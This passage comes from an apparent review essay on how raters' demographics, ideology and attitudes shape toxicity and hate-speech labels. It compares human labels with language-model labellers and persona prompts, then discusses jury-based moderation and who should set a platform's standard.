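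Better agreement with people did not guarantee a more accurate trend. When both models flagged as many comments as people did, a version of Haiku that rated comments from 0 to 100 agreed with the human labels better than Google's Gemma 3 did (kappa of 0.31 versus 0.26). But toxicity fell with depth under both the human labels and Gemma's, while it rose under Haiku's.

The study doesn't divide raters into groups, but the single-rater figures make it unlikely that Haiku reflects some large group's norm. It seems to have learned a shortcut, perhaps because insults often contain "you". This could mislead a fixed-model audit. If one group objected more than another to comments aimed at a particular user, Haiku would match that group better just by reacting to pronouns. An auditor can check for this by rewriting the pronouns and running the audit again. A new classifier trained on Haiku's labels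 could learn the same shortcut.

### People and models on election posts

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six language models label nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election for conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. For comparison, 34 paid raters labelled 1,000 of the posts, with three raters per post.

Raters' political ideology was associated with their speculation labels (Cramér's V of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1) and less strongly with their hate speech labels (0.17). Raters further to the right labelled more posts as hate speech and slightly fewer as speculation. But only six of the 34 raters were conservative and three were Republicans, so one or two people's habits could account for much of this. The significance tests also treated about 3,000 labels as independent, even though they came from the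 same 34 people.

The next table shows Cohen's kappas for the two categories with the highest agreement among people.

| Category | Two people | Two models | Each model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.46 |

Models agreed with each other far more than people did, perhaps because they share shortcuts. Most models also agreed with the human majority more than two people agreed with each other, partly because a majority vote is more stable than one person's label.

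The human majority label is not politically neutral either. If the raters were assigned to posts at random, conservatives would have formed the majority on only about 7% of posts. A model that scores well against these labels has mostly matched liberals and centrists. Wang and colleagues compared the models only with the majority label, so their results show that ideology influenced that label but not which political group the models match. Finding that out would take many more conservative raters, and several raters from each group on every post.

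### Political personas

Recruiting those raters is expensive. One possible alternative is a persona prompt, which describes a person and tells a language model to answer as that person would. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested how such prompts affect decisions about hate speech.

The researchers started with 200,000 machine-written descriptions of people, or personas. Six models answered a 62-question political test in the role of each persona, and the answers placed it on a left–right economic axis and an authoritarian–libertarian social axis. For each model, the researchers selected 400 personas at the extremes and used them to classify posts.

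Changing the model's political persona hardly affected accuracy on average, but it did affect how strict the model was. On 10,000 posts from a general hate speech dataset, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% when playing left-libertarian personas and 31.5% when playing right-authoritarian ones. The gaps were wider on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The table shows the percentage flagged.

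| Target of the post | 70B, left persona | 70B, right persona | 8B, left persona | 8B, right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6 | 51.0 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| Left-wingers | 61.2 | 41.4 | 60.5 | 42.0 |
| Right-wingers | 63.1 | 75.9 | 56.6 | 42.5 |
| Conservatives | 53.9 | 61.6 | 56.2 | 42.0 |

With the large Llama, left-wing and right-wing personas each flagged more of the attacks on their own side, which the researchers describe as a defensive bias. With the smaller Llama, left-wing personas flagged more of everything, including attacks on right-wingers. All of these posts are labeled abusive in the dataset, so the figures measure how many abusive posts each persona caught but not how many harmless posts it would have flagged.

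### Why a persona can't replace a group's members

The two Llama models give opposite results for right-wing personas. With the larger model, these personas are stricter than left-wing personas about attacks on right-wingers, and with the smaller model they are more lenient. Real right-wing raters can't be both, so a researcher who used personas would get a different "group norm" depending on the model. The experiment does not show which model is closer to the truth, because Civelli and colleagues did not compare the personas' decisions with labels from real partisans. They also classified a persona as right-wing based on the answers the model gave when playing it.

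Evidence from real raters suggests that the gap in strictness between conservatives and liberals is not fixed. In the studies by Sap and colleagues, conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did, but rated posts in African-American English as more racist. On the election posts, raters further to the right used the hate speech label more often. The studies used different posts and questions, and the election study had few conservatives, but a persona that is simply more lenient would not reproduce such reversals.

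Personas are also too uniform. On the general hate speech dataset, personas from the same political quadrant had an average kappa of about 0.84 to 0.88 with each other, depending on the model, and personas from different quadrants agreed almost as much, at about 0.83 to 0.84. In the study of LGBTQ+ comments, pairs of real raters from the same US political group had kappas between 0.37 and 0.50. The two studies used different posts, but the gap is large enough that personas probably leave out most of the disagreement within a group. An auditor who relied on them would overestimate how reliable the labels are and could mistake a model's stereotype for a shared standard. Civelli and colleagues cite research which found that personas often explain less than 10% of the variation in people's labels on subjective tasks.

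A fair test of personas requires labels from real members of each group. The scores would form a matrix with a row for each persona, a row for the same model without a persona, and a column for each group's labels. A left-wing persona would be useful if it matched left-wing raters' labels better than both the model without a persona and a right-wing persona did.

Once an auditor has some of those labels, a model's predictions can reduce how many more are needed. *"You" Is Not Toxic* proposes a method of this kind for measuring trends in toxicity. The model predicts the label of every comment, people label a sample drawn with known probabilities, and their answers correct the predictions. Applied to the share of *N* comments that a group would call toxic, the same principle gives

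(1/*N*) Σ *fᵢ* + (1/*N*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)/*πᵢ*

where *fᵢ* is the model's prediction for comment *i*, *yᵢ* is the group's label and *πᵢ* is the probability of choosing that comment for labelling. The first sum covers all comments and the second only the labelled ones.

Suppose a persona flags 30% of 100,000 comments. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, it flags 300 and the group's members flag 220, so the second sum subtracts eight percentage points and the estimate becomes 22%. The correction removes the persona's bias on average, even if the persona is badly wrong about the group. A more accurate persona mainly narrows the margin of error. In the study of news comments, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity that Haiku's labels had shown.

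## What a difference between groups says about their norms

Suppose a score matrix shows a clear own-group advantage for classifiers trained on women's and men's labels, and shuffling the raters rules out chance. It is tempting to conclude that women and men hold different norms about acceptable speech. That conclusion depends on several premises that the matrix doesn't test:

1. Both groups understood the comments equally well.
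2. Both groups paid equal attention.
3. The question asked what raters find acceptable, and not something else on which the groups differ.
4. The women and men who did the rating resemble the women and men the researcher wants to describe.
5. The difference comes with gender itself, and not with another trait that is more common in one group.

### Testing the premises

The first-language result could also be explained by comprehension, since a non-native speaker may miss an insult instead of tolerating it. The same problem arises in the sexism labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets that Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*. Only 73 of the 302 people who rated English tweets came from English-speaking countries, while 223 of the 347 who rated Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking ones.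 All the raters may have been fluent, but even fluent speakers can miss slang and local references. A researcher could test for this by explaining the slang to a random half of each group. If the gap between the groups is smaller among people who saw the explanation, at least part of it came from differences in understanding.

Careless raters can make a group look strict, as stray toxic votes did in the earlier example of two groups with identical norms. Screening doesn't always prevent this. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) accepted only crowd workers who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate of 98% or more. Their 43 recruits rated 1,600 posts and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02, hardly better than chance. The recruits' majority labels matched the posts' original labels 70.8% of the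 time, less than the 78% that would have matched if every post had been labeled harmless. Real disagreement about sexism could contribute to such figures, but so could inattention. Showing raters some comments twice, a few days apart, would help distinguish strict raters from careless ones, who often won't give the same answer again.

The wording of the question matters too. The Wikipedia scale defined a very toxic comment partly as one that is very likely to make the rater leave a discussion. A woman who has faced a lot of harassment might leave sooner than a man, even if they would want moderators to remove the same comments. Asking each rater both whether they would leave and whether the comment should be removed would separate these two judgments. In the experiment on fair moderation, the gap between older and younger raters reversed when the question changed from their own opinion to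 the average American's. And if raters were applying a written rule, their labels may not reflect their own norms at all.

Crowd workers are also an unusual sample. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites research which found that most crowd workers are relatively young, and that older adults can hold different views on ageing from theirs. A researcher can give the few older raters more weight, but that doesn't help if a 70-year-old who labels comments online for money thinks differently from most 70-year-olds.

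Finally, rater traits overlap. In the sexism data, Black raters had 5.50 times the odds of white raters of calling a tweet sexist, holding the other recorded traits constant. Raters living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of raters living in Europe. Multiplying the two gives a Black rater in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a white rater in Europe. Splitting these raters by race alone could therefore make Black raters look stricter or more lenient than white raters, depending on how many of the Black raters lived in Africa. Regression can separate two such traits only if the dataset recorded both and enough raters have one without the other.

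This last premise matters most to a researcher who expects the same gap on another site, with different women and men, and so needs to know why the gap exists. It matters less to a platform that only wants to know whether its classifier fits women's labels worse than men's.

### How much the recorded traits explain

Mohammadi and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives every tweet and every rater its own adjustment. This separates differences between tweets from differences in how readily raters call a tweet sexist. The table shows the variances they report, with each one's share of the total.

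| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual rater | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |

They seem to be wrong in attributing about 8% of the variance to demographic factors. This 8% is the logistic model's residual variance, which is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the data. When that value is added to the three published variances, tweets, raters and language account for 92.3% of the total, which matches the reported figure.

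The coefficient for gender is 0.055 in log-odds, which would contribute about 0.002% of the total variance if half the raters were women. Living in Africa has a much larger coefficient, −2.865, and would contribute about 1.7% if a tenth of the raters lived there. Differences between people with the same recorded traits were far larger than the gender gap. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about ten times the average rater's odds of calling a tweet sexist, while women had 1.06 times men's odds. The variance shares are rough because the researchers gave extra weight to rare combinations of traits, which can distort estimates of variance.

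In an ordinary regression that ignored which labels came from the same tweet or the same person, every trait was highly significant, including gender. Gender and age were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for tweets and raters.

### Predicting people from their groups

Another way to measure how much traits explain is to test whether they help predict a person's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper named after the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group's average describes each member. They found that real groups were no more useful for prediction than random ones. This finding is limited because their network had already seen labels from every rater and used only one trait at a time.

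A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), removed both limitations. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the rater's ID number.

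When the test raters had also appeared in the training data, the four traits improved predictions a little and the rater's ID improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID made no real difference. When the test raters were new, neither the traits nor the IDs helped noticeably. The model couldn't have learned anything from a new rater's ID, but the traits should have helped if it had learned how, say, older women tend to rate.

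To find out what the model had learned instead, the researchers compared raters who had a unique combination of traits with raters who had a common one. The traits helped mainly with the unique raters, so the model was apparently using a combination such as "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify one person whose rating habits it had already seen.

This probably also explains part of the gain that Zhang and Çöltekin attribute to combinations of traits. They split their data by comment, so all but at most one of the 2,263 raters in their hate speech test data also appeared in the training data. The gain also depended on how they encoded the comments. With the RoBERTa language model, F1 rose from 0.702 using the comment alone to 0.710 when they added traits by their best method.

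*When Does Demographic Information Help?* tested hate speech models on raters and comments that were not in the training data. Adding rater traits to fine-tuned models changed AUC by between −0.1 and 0.6 points out of 100. Under the favourable conditions mentioned earlier, where raters disagreed mostly about the test comments, adding traits raised one model's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while adding shuffled traits gave 64.5. The researchers therefore built a model that first makes a prediction from the text, then uses the traits to adjust it, mainly when that prediction is uncertain.

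Their results on a smaller collection of Reddit comments, rated by 262 people, are harder to reconcile with *Beyond Demographics*. This was one of the five datasets in which the earlier study found no benefit for new raters, yet here traits improved AUC by up to 7.5 points. The different metrics may explain part of the discrepancy. AUC rises whenever a model ranks ratings better, while the earlier study's F1 score rises only when the model picks the right one of five answers more often.

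### Comments about the rater's own group

Studies that find clear effects of identity tend to use narrower sets of comments. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* compared how people rated posts attacking their own group with how everyone else rated the same posts. The ratings differed significantly for 16 of 29 groups, with members stricter in ten and more lenient in six.

Most of these differences were mild. To measure their direction, the study took the cases where the two sides disagreed and subtracted the share in which members were more lenient from the share in which they were stricter. The result was usually between −0.25 and 0.25, and a score of 0.25 means that members were stricter in 62.5% of disagreements. The difference was much stronger for transgender raters, but there were few of them, so a handful of people may have had a large influence.

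Of the 1,950 combinations of a rater's trait and a target's trait, 900 showed a significant difference. The tests treated labels from the same person as independent, so the true number is probably lower. But effects that depend on the target are easy to miss in a general dataset. If raters are 20 percentage points more likely to flag attacks on their own group, and such attacks make up 3% of comments, their overall flagging rate rises by only 0.6 points.

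### Attitudes behind the traits

Jiang and colleagues asked their raters about three attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is support for tradition and obedience to authority. Social dominance orientation is a preference for hierarchy between groups. Hostile neosexism includes the belief that feminism puts men at an unfair disadvantage.

| High scorers on | Odds of labelling a post sexist, compared with moderate scorers |
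|---|---|
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 13.6 |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.18 |
| Hostile neosexism | 0.21 |

All three effects were significant after correction for multiple tests, but the effect of gender was not. With 43 raters, though, each row depends on a small number of people. Raters with very high authoritarianism didn't differ significantly from moderate ones, which is odd if the attitude itself matters so much. The study may also have been too small to confirm a gender effect, since men had an estimated 3.2 times women's odds of calling a post sexist, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.073.

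People who score high on one of these scales often score high on the others, yet authoritarianism goes with stricter ratings and social dominance with more lenient ones. A researcher who split the raters into left and right might therefore find no gap, because the two tendencies would offset each other. Sap and colleagues provide firmer evidence that attitudes matter, since they measured the effect of racist beliefs on ratings of anti-Black posts with far more raters.

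### How both findings can hold

Weak prediction from demographics is compatible with real differences between groups, for reasons that simple arithmetic can show.

Two groups of raters can differ on average even when knowing a rater's group wouldn't change the best guess about any single label. In the Wikipedia data, women labelled 18.7% of comments as personal attacks and men labelled 16.0%, so the best guess without reading the comment is "not an attack" for either gender. But the 2.7-point gap is easy to detect over thousands of comments, and a platform that adopted one group's standard instead of the other's would make different decisions.

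Traits are also imperfect proxies for attitudes. Suppose people with a certain attitude flag 30% of comments and everyone else flags 10%. If 60% of one group and 40% of another hold the attitude, the groups flag 22% and 18%. This four-point gap is a fifth of the gap between people with and without the attitude. The groups differ on average, but a classifier trained on either group's majority labels would learn a mixture of two standards.

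An own-group advantage can be good evidence that two sets of labels differ in a way a classifier can learn. It is much weaker evidence that each group has its own norm, and even weaker evidence about any particular member.

### Differences within a group

Merging small groups can hide differences that run in opposite directions. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, transgender women generally rated posts as more hateful than other people did, while transgender men rated them as less hateful. Gay raters were stricter than others, and lesbian raters were more lenient. A researcher who combined all four into one LGBTQ group could find no distinctive standard, even though each of the four differed from other raters.

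Smaller groups often have too few raters for this method. *Jury Learning* reused the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, and its test set had 11,262 raters, of whom 54 were Hispanic conservative men. With five randomly assigned raters per comment, only about one comment in forty would have even one rater from that group, so it would be impossible to train a classifier on the group's majority labels.

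### Predicting individuals first and grouping them afterwards

One approach is to train a single model on everybody's ratings, have it predict how each person would rate a new comment, and combine the predictions for whichever group is of interest. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a moderator choose the composition of a twelve-person jury by race, gender and politics. The system picks raters who match, predicts each one's toxicity rating on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries and classifies the comment as toxic if the median of the averages is at least 1.

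*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) automated the choice of jurors. Its system predicts which group a comment targets, and then how raters from that group would judge it. Both studies used Kumar and colleagues' data. The table gives the average error in predicting one person's rating.

| Information given to the model | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
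| Text only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text and traits | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Text, traits and rater ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Text, traits and survey answers | – | 0.69 |

Rater IDs helped in one study and hurt in the other. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model makes poor use of a number that has no meaning as text. The survey covered raters' experiences and opinions of online content, so their best result could mean that such opinions matter. The model could also have been identifying individual raters again, because fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles of traits and answers belonged to more than one rater.

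One of their results suggests that identification isn't the whole explanation. A model given only the rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, as low as that of the model given all the demographic traits. An average of 31 raters shared each combination of those three answers, although some combinations were much more common than others. The results for single traits look less reliable. Adding gender alone raised the error to 1.0. Even an uninformative trait shouldn't raise it that much, so chance in training may account for sizeable differences between these models.

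Modelling individuals avoids treating a group as one person, but it relies on other assumptions. The predictions have to be accurate for the people on the jury, most of whom supplied about 20 ratings. An average error of 0.61 is large when the line between toxic and non-toxic is at 1. The raters still have to represent their groups, since the model can only draw jurors from the original raters. Their misunderstandings and careless answers also affect its predictions. Someone also has to decide which traits determine the makeup of the jury.

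Who sits on the jury seems to matter. Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries whose share of non-White members was 2.9 times that of the dataset's raters. On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, especially on comments that divided the raters. But the ordinary classifier was a different model, so some reversals would probably have occurred with any jury. Gordon and colleagues could have isolated the effect of jury membership by using the same model to compare the moderators' juries with juries that matched the dataset's mix of raters.

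### Why measurement can't choose the standard

Even perfect measurement would not settle which group a classifier should follow. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier is neutral, even in a community where everyone agrees, because a classifier trained on past judgements applies those judgements to future speech, while a healthy public sphere sometimes needs to change what it permits.

They also think no formula can settle whose norms a model should reflect, because some communities may legitimately want a safe space with unusual rules, and others may want as wide a range of participants as possible. Some choices are still better than others, but someone has to defend the choice with reasons other than a score.

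One reply is that a platform should write a single standard and apply it to everyone. Users can then know the rule in advance and appeal when a moderator misapplies it. The company also has to take responsibility for its decisions. Gordon and colleagues worry that a company could use juries to avoid taking a position on policy and then blame the jury for unpopular decisions.

This is a good argument about procedure, but it doesn't refute the claim that no classifier is neutral, because whoever writes the rule still chooses between the competing norms. A rule can be fair in that it applies equally to everyone and still suit some people much better than others. Juries can also meet part of the objection if the company publishes their composition and lets users challenge it, as Gordon and colleagues recommend.

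The other reply is that the people a comment targets should have more say. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these people bear the harm and that their experience makes them better at recognising it. Jiang and colleagues connect the point about experience to standpoint theory, which holds that only people with the relevant experience can recognise subtle abuse.

Two groups may label a comment differently because one understands it better or because one wants stricter moderation, and these reasons support different policies. If members of a group recognise a coded insult that outsiders miss, the labels differ because of comprehension, not norms. The platform could explain the insult in its written rules, and outsiders could then learn to apply them. If both sides understand the comment and members want it tolerated less, their claim rests on who bears the harm. That can be a strong claim, but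 showing that members know more than outsiders wouldn't settle it.

Giving targets more weight is also difficult in practice. The system of Fleisig and colleagues named exactly the right target groups for 58 of 100 test comments. They acknowledge that it struggles when a comment accuses one group of harming another, since both could be considered the affected party. Members of a target group also disagree with each other, and in the comparison of 29 groups they were sometimes more lenient than outsiders. The researchers warn against treating a group as having one opinion and say that predictions shouldn't replace recruiting its members.

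### Who bears each kind of mistake

A hypothetical forum has 10,000 comments. In 100, people use slurs to attack gay users. In another 300, gay users apply the same words to themselves or their friends in a friendly way. The forum can choose between two classifiers, neither of which makes mistakes on the other 9,600 comments.

| | Lenient classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 40 | 10 |
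| Friendly comments removed | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Switching to the strict classifier would remove 30 more attacks and 50 more friendly comments. Missed attacks hurt the people who read them, while wrongful removals hurt the people who wrote the comments and perhaps the friends they were talking to. Many people in both groups are gay, so giving gay users more weight doesn't settle which classifier to use. Someone who reads the forum but never posts may prefer the strict classifier, while someone who jokes with friends there may prefer the lenient one.

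The scores also don't determine which classifier the forum should use. The lenient classifier has higher accuracy because it makes 50 mistakes instead of 70. The strict one has higher balanced accuracy because attacks are rare, so each missed attack counts for more. If the forum cares only about these two kinds of mistake, the choice depends on how many friendly comments it would give up to prevent one attack, which no set of labels records. It should choose the strict classifier if that number is more than about 1.7.

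What counts as a mistake depends on how the rule is written. Under "no slurs", all 300 friendly comments break the rule, so the strict classifier removes too few of them. Under "no slurs used to attack people", all 60 of its removals are wrong.

Binns and colleagues suggest that platforms wanting more diverse participation find out whether under-represented users leave mainly because of abuse or censorship, then reduce the kind of moderation error that drives them away. A platform could ask people why they left, but it would still have to decide whether keeping those users matters more than keeping others who would leave under the new standard.
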